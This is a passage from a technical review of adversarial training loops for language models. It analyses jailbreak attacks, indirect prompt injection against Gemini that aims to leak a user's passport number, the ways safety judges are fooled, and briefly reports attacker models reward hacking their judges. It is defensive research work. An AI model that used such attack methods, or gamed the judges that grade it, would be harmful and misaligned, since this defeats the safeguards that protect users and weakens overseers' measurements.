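
Wang and colleagues tested their defender against the loop's own attacker, using goals outside the training set, and against attack methods the loop had never used. After one round, the defender resisted almost everything the loop's attacker wrote. The results against the other methods are mixed, and the most important one depends on a judge whose reliability is doubtful.

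### The loop's own attacker, round by round

The first test uses eight prompts for each of the 100 test goals. Wang and colleagues call these "unseen attacks" because both the goals and the prompts are new. But the prompts come from the attacker whose earlier successes the defender trained on, so the test measures resistance to new prompts from a familiar attacker.

| Attacker | Defender | Goals broken |
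|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | RR | 55% |
| After its first-round training | RR | 73% |
| Same attacker | First-round defender | 4% |
| After the midpoint of the second round | First-round defender | 7% |
| After its second-round training | First-round defender | 9% |
| Same attacker | Second-round defender | 7% |

The attacker's rise from 55% to 73% and the defender's cut from 73% to 4% are too large to be chance, but the later changes are much smaller. With 100 goals, each percentage point is one goal. The 95% interval is about 5% to 16% for the 9% result and about 3% to 14% for the final 7%. These intervals mostly overlap, so the drop from nine goals to seven is no evidence that the second defender update helped. Even the attacker's recovery from 4% to 9% could be chance. The intervals also don't account for judge errors or variation between training runs.

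The final 7% was measured at a time that favored the defender, just after it had trained on that attacker's successes and before the attacker had trained against it. At the same point in the first round the figure was 4%, and it rose to 9% as the attacker trained against the new defender. The experiment ended before the attacker could do the same in a third round.

The attacker improved against LAT, the hardened model that took no part in the loop, so a weaker attacker is an unlikely explanation for the low rates. Against LAT, the starting attacker broke 39% of the goals, the first-round attacker 57%, and the second-round attacker 60%, though the last increase is again only three goals. The first-round attacker broke only 4% against the defender trained on its prompts, so that defender had learned something that LAT had not.

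The defender also learned to resist the published attacks from the warm start. The success rate of the attack that hides requests in code fell from 68.5% to 0% after one round, and the second-round defender resisted all the others that Wang and colleagues tested. The attacker had used these strategies in the loop, so the result shows that the training worked on familiar kinds of attack, but not how the defender copes with unfamiliar ones.

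### What eight tries can show

The 7% figure depends on the budget of eight prompts per goal. Suppose every prompt had the same independent chance p of success, whatever the goal. Then:

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.07, so p ≈ 0.9%

With 80 prompts per goal, the same defender would look far weaker:

1 − (1 − p)⁸⁰ = 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

This calculation shows how much the budget could matter, but it is a poor forecast because neither assumption holds. Goals differ in difficulty, so a defender may fail easily on a minor offense and only rarely on a serious one. The table gives three invented sets of goals that would all produce 7% with eight prompts.

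| Difficulty of the goals | 8 prompts | 80 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 7% | 52% |
| 14% of goals have an even chance of breaking within 8 prompts, and the rest never break | 7% | 14% |
| 7% of goals always break, and the rest never do | 7% | 7% |

The prompts aren't independent either, because one attacker writes all eight from the same instructions. If one prompt fails, similar ones will probably fail too.

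The simple rule, which assumes that every suffix has an equal and independent chance of success, can be far off. Against Vicuna-13B, AdvPrompter's attacker succeeded on 19.5% of the test goals with one suffix per goal. The rule gives 89% for ten suffixes, but the measured rate was 67.5%. On Vicuna-7B, Paulus and colleagues found that the success rate levelled off at around ten suffixes.

So 80 samples from Wang and colleagues' attacker would probably break fewer than 52% of the goals. An attacker that revises its prompts after each failure could do better than repeated sampling, so 52% isn't an upper limit for other attackers. Measuring the 80-sample rate directly would have taken only 8,000 prompts, a quarter of the number the loop sends in its first search step.

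### Attacks from outside the loop

For the second test, Wang and colleagues used five held-out attacks. The table shows the success rates they report.

| Attack | LAT | RR | First-round defender | Second-round defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Adaptive Attack | 0% | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| FewShot | 11.25% | 3.75% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

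(This AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm. It shares only its name with the gradient-guided search that Paulus and colleagues compared with AdvPrompter.)

Three of the five attacks never succeeded against RR, so they could show a loss of robustness but not a gain. RR also had little room to improve against FewShot. FewShot's success rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 test cases, so the training probably reduced its successes from three to one.

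AutoDAN and UAT are also weak tests for a model that has had safety training. *HarmBench* (2024), which compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, reports success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat of 0.5% for AutoDAN and 4.5% for UAT. AutoPrompt reached 15.3%, and GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search, reached 32.5%. Wang and colleagues report no results for GCG, PAIR or TAP, which would have been harder tests.

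The remaining attack, Simple Adaptive Attack, combines a fixed template with a random search for a suffix. The search keeps changes that make a compliant opening more likely, so it adapts to the defender it is attacking. The average success rate over the five attacks fell from 20.75% to 7.85%, and this attack accounts for 12.4 of those 12.9 percentage points.

Taken at face value, the first round is a clear case of overfitting to the search. The success rate of the loop's own attacker fell from 73% to 4%, while that of Simple Adaptive Attack fell only from 100% to 96%. In the second round, Simple Adaptive Attack's rate dropped by 58 points, while the own attacker's rate hardly moved. A developer who watched only the loop's own attacker would have wrongly expected a large improvement in the first round and almost none in the second. The 58-point drop is puzzling because the two defenders probably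 had very similar training, and Wang and colleagues don't explain it.

But the 100% comes from a rule-based judge. When a language model judged the same attacks, it rated RR as resisting most of them. This is plausible because Zou and colleagues trained RR to break down when it starts to produce harmful text. An attack could produce the compliant opening that the search targets, and so satisfy the rule, without getting anything harmful afterwards.

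If the model judge is right, RR was much less vulnerable to begin with, and the 96% doesn't show that the first round's training failed to generalize. The later drop to 38% is also less impressive, since the second-round defender may just have begun more of its answers with a refusal. Wang and colleagues don't publish the model judge's rates for either trained defender. Without those rates, this attack doesn't establish overfitting, though it remains a reasonable suspicion.

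The comparison with LAT is harder to dismiss. LAT stopped Simple Adaptive Attack completely, even under the strict rule, but Wang and colleagues' final attacker broke 60% of the goals against it. Against the second-round defender, Simple Adaptive Attack broke 38% and the final attacker broke 7%. Each model did better against the kind of attack closer to its own training, so which model ranks higher would depend on the attack the evaluator chose.

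### How a defender overfits to a search

The success rate per prompt that the loop measures is an average over the prompts its attacker writes:

measured success rate = Σ q(x) s(x)

The attacker's overall success rate is the sum of q(x)s(x) over all prompts, where q(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x and s(x) is the probability that x succeeds. Refusal training reduces this rate mainly by lowering s(x) for prompts with a high q(x). A kind of prompt that the attacker almost never writes adds almost nothing to the rate, however often it succeeds.

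In this invented example, the attacker writes three kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Share of the attacker's prompts | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Y | 19.9% | 10% | 1% |
| Z | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |

The average success rate per prompt falls from 10% to 0.6%. With eight independent prompts per goal, the rate per goal falls from 57% to about 5%, roughly what Wang and colleagues measured. But an attacker who used only Z prompts would still succeed on 57% of the goals.

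Several features of their loop could produce a gap like this, including the narrow range of prompts the attacker proposes. The attacker writes readable requests, so it would hardly ever produce the kind of suffix that a random search over tokens finds. Training it on its successes can narrow the range further.

The warm start adds to the problem because the attackers in both rounds derive from one model that learned from ten papers. An approach that is absent from those papers and hard for that model to invent is likely to be missing from both the training and test attacks, so testing with the latest attacker tends to miss the same approaches as the earlier one.

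With a fixed budget, the search finds few examples of rare weaknesses. In a search step of 32,000 prompts, the attacker in the example would write about 32 prompts of kind Z, and about three would succeed. Three refusals among thousands of training examples may teach the defender very little, while an outsider who knows about Z can use the entire budget on it.

Finally, the attacker may be too weak to find the attacks that still work. At 4% per goal, the first search step of the second round would yield only about 160 successes, down from about 3,000 in the first. If the attacker's training data still includes the old successes, only about one example in twenty would be new, and the attacker would mostly practice attacks that the defender already resists.

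A stalled attacker and a robust defender can produce the same low number. The small change on LAT, from 57% to 60%, is equally consistent with an attacker that had nearly stopped improving and one that was specializing against the new defender.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

After training, the search used in training should fail whether the defender has become robust or has only overfit to that search. The two cases differ in how the defender responds to other attacks.

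| Change to the attack | If the defender is robust | If it has overfitted to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Train the attacker further against the new defender | Success recovers slowly and stays low | Success recovers quickly |
| Start again with another attacker model and other strategies | Success stays low | Success returns toward its original level |
| Run another kind of search against the new defender | Success falls about as much as it did for the training search | Success falls much less |

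Giving the same attacker more tries is a less informative test of robustness. An attacker stuck in a narrow range of prompts will keep writing ones that the defender has learned to resist, so its success rate may stay low even if the defender has overfitted.

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and its success rate rose from 4% to 9%. This small rise is consistent with a robust defender, but the attacker also had few successes to learn from, which could also explain it. They did not start again with a different attacker. Their only informative test with another kind of search was Simple Adaptive Attack, whose judge is disputed.

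Older work on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, suggests setting a high standard for calling a defender robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses, even though the defenses' developers had tried to test them with attacks adapted to each one. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need careful tuning to the specific defense.

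If that is still true, retraining an attacker with a fixed recipe is only a partial test. But the conclusion dates from 2020, and an attacker that analyzes why its prompts failed already does some of this tuning.

A suspiciously good defense can also hold up under further tests. *REAP* (2022) studied adversarial patches, patterns placed on an object to mislead an image detector. Adversarial training worked so well that the researchers suspected "catastrophic" overfitting, in which models memorize the training attacks without becoming robust. They tried patches made with other models or with synthetic data, and patches tailored to individual cases. None was very effective, and the researchers tentatively concluded that the robustness was real. A sharp drop in the training attack's success is therefore a reason to test further, but it doesn't prove overfitting.

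### AdvPrompter: retraining the attacker

Paulus and colleagues ran one of these tests in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. They used trained AdvPrompter attackers to write 2,000 attack prompts for each of two defenders, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They then fine-tuned each defender to refuse the prompts written for it, in one pass through the data. The table shows the share of validation goals on which the unchanged attackers succeeded.

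| Defender | One suffix per goal | Six suffixes per goal | General knowledge score (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, original | 43.3% | 81.8% | 47.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, hardened | 0.9% | 3.8% | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 58.7% | 93.3% | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B, hardened | 0.0% | 1.9% | 59.1 |

Both defenders looked almost immune until Paulus and colleagues trained the attackers further, running the beam search against the hardened defenders. They describe the resulting attack as roughly three times less effective than the attack on the original models. Applied to the one-suffix rates in the table, that would mean about 14% for Vicuna-7B and 20% for Mistral-7B.

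By this estimate, about a third of the apparent improvement disappeared once the attacker could respond. The remaining two thirds is a real gain against this attack method, because the attacker could search again for weaknesses and still did much worse than before. Paulus and colleagues did not test the hardened defenders with any other attack, and they left further cycles of attacker and defender training to future work.

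In both AdvPrompter's and Wang and colleagues' experiments, the defender's training almost eliminated successes by the attacker it had trained against. AdvPrompter's attacker then recovered to perhaps 14–20% with a single suffix, while Wang and colleagues' attacker reached only 9% with eight prompts. Wang and colleagues' defender may be more robust, since it started from RR and trained on a wider variety of prompts. Another possible reason for the gap is that AdvPrompter's attacker could learn from near misses, whereas Wang and colleagues' attacker trained only on successes, which had become rare.

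### R2D2: strong on suffixes, weak against TAP

*HarmBench* also introduced R2D2, a hardened model and the clearest early example of uneven protection. Its training uses GCG attacks, which take about 20 minutes per prompt to build from scratch, so the method keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves them as the defender changes. Each of the 500 training steps takes eight prompts from the pool, applies five steps of GCG to each, and updates the defender. Every 50 steps, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

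For an attack prompt x, the opening t that GCG is trying to obtain and a fixed refusal r, the defender's loss is:

loss = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + ordinary fine-tuning loss

The first term makes the harmful opening less likely, the second makes the refusal more likely, and the third uses harmless conversations from UltraChat to preserve general ability. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it has the same base model and conversation data but was not trained against GCG.

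| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, the training attack | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| UAT | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| FewShot | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Training against GCG protected the model almost as well against AutoPrompt and UAT, which search for strings of tokens in a similar way. It gave little protection against TAP, which runs a beam search over whole prompts. *HarmBench* notes that the gains were smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, naming PAIR, TAP and FewShot.

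The results for human-written jailbreaks suggest that R2D2 learned more than how to recognize garbled suffixes. These jailbreaks look nothing like GCG's prompts, yet their success rate fell by about four fifths. Part of the explanation is that Zephyr 7B had little resistance to begin with. On the benchmark's standard goals, which come without extra context, it complied with 83% of requests that used no attack, while R2D2 complied with 1%. Learning to refuse harmful requests of any kind would have stopped many of the simpler attacks.

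R2D2 had learned to refuse nearly all of those same standard goals when a user asked directly. TAP, which can rephrase the requests as it searches, still succeeded against R2D2 76.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% against Zephyr 7B.

This may be partly because the loss penalizes the specific opening that GCG aims for, whereas TAP accepts any answer that fulfills the goal, however it begins. A defender could learn to avoid that opening and still provide the harmful content after a different one.

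R2D2 trained against token-level suffixes and failed against rewritten prompts. Wang and colleagues' defender trained on rewritten prompts, and its worst published result came from a suffix search. Both cases suggest that the defender became resistant mainly to the kind of attack it trained on, but only R2D2 was tested against several strong attacks from outside its training.

### Gemini: rerunning beam search on the hardened model

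*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about beam search. It describes how Google DeepMind hardened Gemini 2.5, which Google has since replaced. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for a user. In these tests, the hidden text is meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. A program checks whether Gemini made the correct function call with the correct number, so the doubts about judges in Simple Adaptive Attack don't apply to these results.

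Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks:

- Beam search starts from a plain instruction and adds random tokens to the end. It keeps additions that make the harmful function call more likely, and drops the low-scoring candidates from its beam.
- TAP rewrites the whole text. They replaced its usual rating with a measure of how closely Gemini's output matches the desired function call.
- Actor-Critic uses one model to propose texts and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability of success.

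A separate model expanded successful texts from all three into many thousands of training examples. Shi and colleagues obtained safe responses to these by adding a warning to the prompt and filtering the results. They used the pairs for supervised fine-tuning and also applied reinforcement learning.

They then reran the attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the success rate of the best text each attack found, measured on conversations the attack had not used.

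| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

After training, the average success rate of beam search fell from 87% to 2%, while the average over the other two attacks fell from 91% to 62%. An evaluator who reran only beam search might therefore have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The training had included successful texts from all three attacks, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Random tokens at the end of an email may be much easier to recognize than a well-written instruction, and a defender can learn to spot them without learning when to trust an email.

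Similarly, the protection against beam search carried over fully to the calendar tool, which was not in the training data, but the protection against TAP mostly did not. TAP's 94.6% success rate there is close to no protection.

TAP also needed fewer queries to reach its best text against Gemini 2.5, taking 2,160 in both tests, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

Old attacks were misleading here too. Before rerunning the searches, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing texts optimized against Gemini 2.0, with five tools outside the training data. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They say that without the new searches they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

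Differences in robustness between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 may not be due to adversarial training alone, because the models differ in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general capability made natural-language attacks harder to stop. They had previously found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would have separated the two effects, but they report no such comparison.

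Beam search's 0% may also overstate the protection. The search depends on small rises in the probability of success, and a hardened model might give it no useful signal even if an effective suffix exists. Shi and colleagues suspect something like this happened in their earlier tests of various defenses around Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defense, texts optimized against the undefended model worked better than texts optimized against the defended one. A thorough test therefore needs both old attacks and new searches.

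Even the new searches used the same three algorithms that had supplied the training data. Shi and colleagues accept that the training may give some protection against other attacks, but say nobody can quantify protection against unknown attacks.

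## What happens when the judge is wrong?

A search keeps every prompt that the judge counts as a success, including any it counts by mistake. This was a minor problem in the Gemini tests, because a program could check whether Gemini had sent the passport number. Deciding whether a written answer is harmful is much harder, and most loops use another language model to do it.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake: it can label a harmless answer unsafe (a false success) or a harmful answer safe (a missed success).

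### The two-model judge

Wang and colleagues use two models as their judge. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, uses the goal and the defender's answer to label the answer safe or unsafe. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, then rates the same answer from 1 to 5. The attack counts as a success only if Llama Guard labels the answer unsafe and Qwen rates it at least 4.

Qwen was added to correct mistakes that Llama Guard made because of bias or unreadable text, such as RR's output. It can overturn an "unsafe" label but not a "safe" one. The scoring rules also give a rating of 4 to defender answers that contain prohibited content but do not directly do what the user wanted.

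The same judge chooses the training data and measures the success rates of both the loop's attacker and the published attacks from the warm start. If it consistently misses one kind of harm, attacks that cause that harm go into the failure buffer, the defender never trains on them, and they count as failures in the evaluation.

Wang and colleagues say they could not check every label in the loop but checked a small number by hand, "especially all the safety evaluation results". Their reported success rates are therefore more trustworthy than the labels in their training data, but they don't report how often they disagreed with the judge.

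### Why the labels get worse as the defender improves

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. If a share r of all prompts truly succeeds, the share of false successes in the buffer is:

false share = 0.02(1 − r) / [0.9r + 0.02(1 − r)]

The table applies this to a search step of 32,000 prompts.

| Prompts that truly succeed | Real successes in the buffer | False successes in the buffer | False share |
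|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8,640 | 448 | 5% |
| 10% | 2,880 | 576 | 17% |
| 3% | 864 | 621 | 42% |
| 1% | 288 | 634 | 69% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. The labels get worse because fewer attacks succeed, which leaves more failures for the judge to flag by mistake. A loop that improves its defender therefore tends to lower the quality of its new training data.

Keeping the old attacks can hide this decline. If the first round matches the top row and the second matches the bottom row, only 11% of the combined buffer is false. But 69% of the new examples are false, and the new examples are meant to teach the defender what it has not yet learned.

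The 2% false-alarm rate is only an illustration, and it is probably too high for Wang and colleagues' judge. With eight prompts per goal and independent mistakes, a judge with that rate would count about 15% of goals as broken even if the defender never failed. They measured 4% after the first round, which corresponds to flagging about 0.5% of prompts, correctly or not. But false alarms at that rate could account for the whole 4%. The later rise from 4% to 9% could also come partly from the attacker learning to trigger false alarms. The hand checks are the main reason to think that most of the counted successes were real.

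### What the attacker and the defender learn from mistakes

Rejection fine-tuning gives a false success the same weight as a real one. The attacker can therefore learn to produce harmless questions close to the goal, because the defender answers them and the judge wrongly counts the answers as help with the goal. Wang and colleagues' judge makes this easier because it is given the goal and the answer but not the attack prompt. The judge's feedback on failed attacks also lets the attacker learn what the judge rejects, as well as what the defender refuses.

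*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a related problem with reinforcement learning. In early experiments, attackers trained on one goal, with rewards from an automatic detector, usually wrote simpler attacks and more often engaged in reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing the intended task.

Each false success gives the defender a training example that pairs the prompt with a refusal. This may do no harm if the prompt was malicious and the defender gave a useless answer. But if the prompt had drifted into a harmless question, the example trains the defender to over-refuse. The measured attack success rate would still fall. In the bottom row of the table, the judge flags 2.9% of all prompts. A defender that learned to refuse only the false successes would lower that rate to 0.9% without becoming safer.

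Wang and colleagues print four successful attacks from the second round, and some of the answers contain little harmful information:

- For a goal about illegal streaming, the defender identifies which of several options in the prompt is illegal, but doesn't explain how to do it.
- For a goal about household poisons, the printed part of the answer repeats facts that the prompt had supplied.
- For a goal about a fake employment contract, the printed part is mostly standard legal wording.
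- For a goal about a celebrity's home address, the defender gives a specific address, which would be a real privacy violation if it is correct.

The paper cuts some of these answers short, so the full versions may be worse. Four selected examples also can't show how common false successes were in the buffer.

Wallace and colleagues use a filter that might have removed the second example. It rejects attacks that already contain the disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer gives the user nothing materially new. Another filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.

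### How often safety judges are wrong

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. They use "empty jailbreak" to mean an attack that gets past a refusal but obtains nothing useful. They tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

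Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores an answer as follows:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while the ratings for specificity and convincingness range from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but rates 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness scores 0.375 overall. A judge that checks only for refusals would count it as a complete success.

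On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings. GPT-4 Judge, which rates harmfulness on a five-point scale as Qwen does in the loop, gave scores 0.21 higher. StrongREJECT and the *HarmBench* classifier were each off by about 0.01.

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. They applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway. The attacks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied the attacks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. A search that rewards any answer other than a refusal may therefore favor attacks that lower the quality of the answer.

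More recent tests have given conflicting results on how reliable judges are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human labels. The best was JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was 92.3% accurate on one set and 95.2% on the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human labels, found that four judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on average.

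Much of this gap probably comes from how the audit's answers were chosen. The audit labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Its results therefore don't describe how judges perform on everything a defender writes. They are still highly relevant to a training loop, because a success buffer also consists of answers that a judge has flagged, and Qwen is used to find the mistakes among them.

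In the audit, human raters judged 5,205 of the flagged answers harmless and 1,437 harmful. The paper reverses the percentages for these two groups, but the counts fit its statement that higher harm ratings were rarer. The raters counted an answer as harmful even if it tried to comply but got the facts wrong, so a strict standard for accuracy can't explain the false successes.

Repeated sampling made the problem worse. One attack in the audit tried up to 10,000 variations of a request, giving the judge many chances to make a mistake. Against one small model, this attack had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correcting for false successes.

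RR was trained with circuit breakers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test models trained this way, but warns that their unreadable outputs could make judges even less accurate.

### Optimizing against an imperfect score

Random mistakes are only part of the problem, because a search selects for high scores, including those the judge gives by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with reward models, which score the quality of answers. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then drew n answers, kept the one that a smaller model scored highest, and checked the large model's score for it.

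As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell. They fitted it with this formula:

true score = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the scoring model's errors cancel that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is 0.80 at n = 8, peaks at 1.00 at about n = 150, and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000.

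Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes. If a score is partly random noise, picking the highest score favors answers with lucky noise, so the gain is smaller than it looks. Strong selection also finds unusual answers that were not in the scoring model's training data, and the model's scores for these may be badly wrong. They think this second effect mainly causes the fall.

They left beam search for future work, and their reward models were not safety judges. Wang and colleagues' search also draws only eight prompts at first and stops using the rating once a prompt succeeds, so a single search puts limited optimization pressure on the judge. But the attacker then trains on the results and searches again with the same judge. A beam that ranked prompts by Qwen's ratings would increase that pressure.

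A better scoring model delays the problem. Gao and colleagues got higher true scores with larger scoring models and more training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) suggests that true scores rise slowly as training data grows. It fits the best achievable true gain as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of human-style comparisons used for training. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by about 40%.

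### What a second judge would fix

Requiring two judges to agree removes the false successes that only one of them flags. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested Llama Guard 3 8B on 100 examples, half safe and half unsafe. It wrongly flagged 12% of the safe answers and missed 4% of the unsafe ones. If those rates held in the loop and 1% of prompts truly succeeded, about 93% of the attacks it flagged would be false successes. To bring the false-alarm rate to 2%, Qwen, the other judge, would have to reject five of every six of Llama Guard's false alarms. Llama Guard's false-alarm rate in the loop is probably lower than 12%, because most failures are plain refusals that are easy to recognize.

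Two judges help less if they make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on answers that all the other judges got wrong. Averaging several judges' scores did not solve the problem.

Requiring agreement also can't recover a success that Llama Guard misses. Eiras and colleagues found that adding harmless text before and after an answer raised Llama Guard's miss rate from 4% to 28%, although the harmful content was still there. An attacker could happen to find prompts that produce such answers, but the loop would discard them as failures.

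Evaluating with a separate judge would show whether the attacker had specialized in fooling the training judge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* trained attackers with a language model as the judge and tested them with detectors from garak, a tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The trained attackers still did better than the original model, so their improvement was not limited to exploiting the training judge. Wang and colleagues used other judges for the held-out attacks, including the disputed rule-based one for Simple Adaptive Attack, but not for their own attacker.

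### What a stricter threshold would fix

Wang and colleagues could accept only answers that Qwen rates 5, which would exclude those that contain prohibited content but don't fulfill the goal. Suppose this lowered the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5%, but also lowered the share of real successes it caught from 90% to 60%. If 1% of prompts truly succeed, the share of accepted prompts that are false successes would fall from 69% to 45%. But the loop would also lose a third of its real examples when they are hardest to find.

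Adjusting the judge's score threshold helps only if the scores separate real successes from false ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a harmful answer above a harmless one, depending on the attack. Random guessing would give 50%, so no threshold would have worked well.

### What human checks would fix

People can catch mistakes that automated judges share, and they have fewer flagged attacks to check as the defender improves. In the example, they would read 9,088 flagged attacks when 30% of prompts succeed, but only 922 when 1% do. The automated labels are least reliable when few prompts succeed, which is also when checking every new success by hand takes the least work.

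Checking a random sample can also correct the success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged attacks that are real. When 1% of prompts succeed, the judge in the example reports 2.9% and has a precision of 31%, so the corrected rate is 0.9%. This is still below 1% because the judge misses some successful attacks.

The developer would need a new sample for each defender and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which one judge underestimates the success rate against one system, at 0.46, and overestimates it against another, at 0.60, because its error rates differ between the two systems. Using the same judge before and after training therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

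Human raters also disagree about borderline answers and may not know whether technical instructions would work. Missed successes are even harder to find by hand. If 1% of prompts succeed, the failure buffer would receive 32 real successes among about 31,000 attempts, so someone who read 1,000 random attempts from it would expect to find only one.

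## Which changes to the search or the loop reduce overfitting?

A better judge would give the loop more accurate labels, but the search would still produce the same narrow range of prompts. To widen that range, some researchers have replaced the search, and others have changed how the attacker and defender learn from each other.

### Is beam search the right search?

Beam search over prompts succeeds more often than revising prompts without branching, but methods that collect reusable strategies now do better than both. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *MAGIC*. PAIR, which revises prompts without branching, succeeded on 44% of goals. TAP, which uses a form of beam search, succeeded on 64%, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies, succeeded on 75%. Each attack has its own settings, so these results compare complete methods more than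 search algorithms.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks with the same budget of 60 queries per goal, and TAP had the lowest success rate on every model. This budget puts TAP at a disadvantage because, at its usual settings, it can use all 60 queries in the first three of its ten steps.

Neither comparison measures how varied the successful prompts are, which matters more for training. Beam search makes each new candidate from a single earlier one. Genetic search keeps a population of candidates and can combine parts of two of them into a new one.

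Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces*, adapt this idea to models that write one token at a time:

1. The model writes an initial population of texts, and a reward function scores them.
2. The search draws two parents, with better odds for higher-scoring texts.
3. The model writes a new text using only tokens that appear in one of the parents (crossover). At each position, there is a small chance that it may use any token (mutation).
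4. The search draws the next population from the old and new texts together.

The chance of drawing a text depends on its rank, which is 0 for the best:

P(text) ∝ 1 / (κN + rank)

N is the population size, and κ controls how strongly the search favors the best texts. With N = 10 and κ = 0.1, the best text has a 34% chance of being the first parent, and the bottom five, which a beam of width 5 would have discarded, have a combined 22% chance.

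Kim and colleagues apply the algorithm to delivery routes, attack prompts and molecules. It clearly beat repeated sampling on four kinds of routing problem. Routes are an easier case, though, because a good stretch of one route usually remains useful in another, whereas words from two good attacks may not combine into anything sensible. Crossover between tokens also varies wording more than strategy, so crossing two role-play prompts will probably produce another role-play prompt.

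### Recombining strategies instead of words

CEMMA, the loop for image-and-text models, searches at the level of strategy. A language model applies three operations to the text of each attack. Mutation rewords a prompt. Crossover applies the structure of a successful prompt to a failed one while keeping the failed prompt's goal. Differential evolution compares a successful prompt with a failed one of the same type, then applies the difference to a third prompt. Beam search would usually have dropped the failed prompts that crossover and differential evolution use. If no prompt in a generation succeeds, CEMMA returns to its original seed prompts, so it can't get permanently stuck with a weak population.

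*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* first tests this search against a fixed model. On one benchmark, the seed prompts succeeded 39% of the time. The best generation reached 79% when GPT-5 rewrote the prompts and 63% with the weakest of five rewriting models. Mutation alone soon stopped helping. When the population contained only one type of attack, its success rate stayed near its starting value, so most of the gain came from moving structure between attack types.

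The evidence that this variety helps the defender is weaker. One attack was tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B using goals from a benchmark outside the training data. Its success rate fell from 73.3% to 6.2% after training on fixed attacks and to 0% after training with CEMMA. The success rate of a held-out variant of another attack fell from 50% to 0% with either kind of training. Both attacks are closely related to ones used in training. The paper also warns that repeated rewriting can gradually change a prompt's meaning, which would add to the false successes in the archive.

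### DARWIN: choosing the next strategy after a failure

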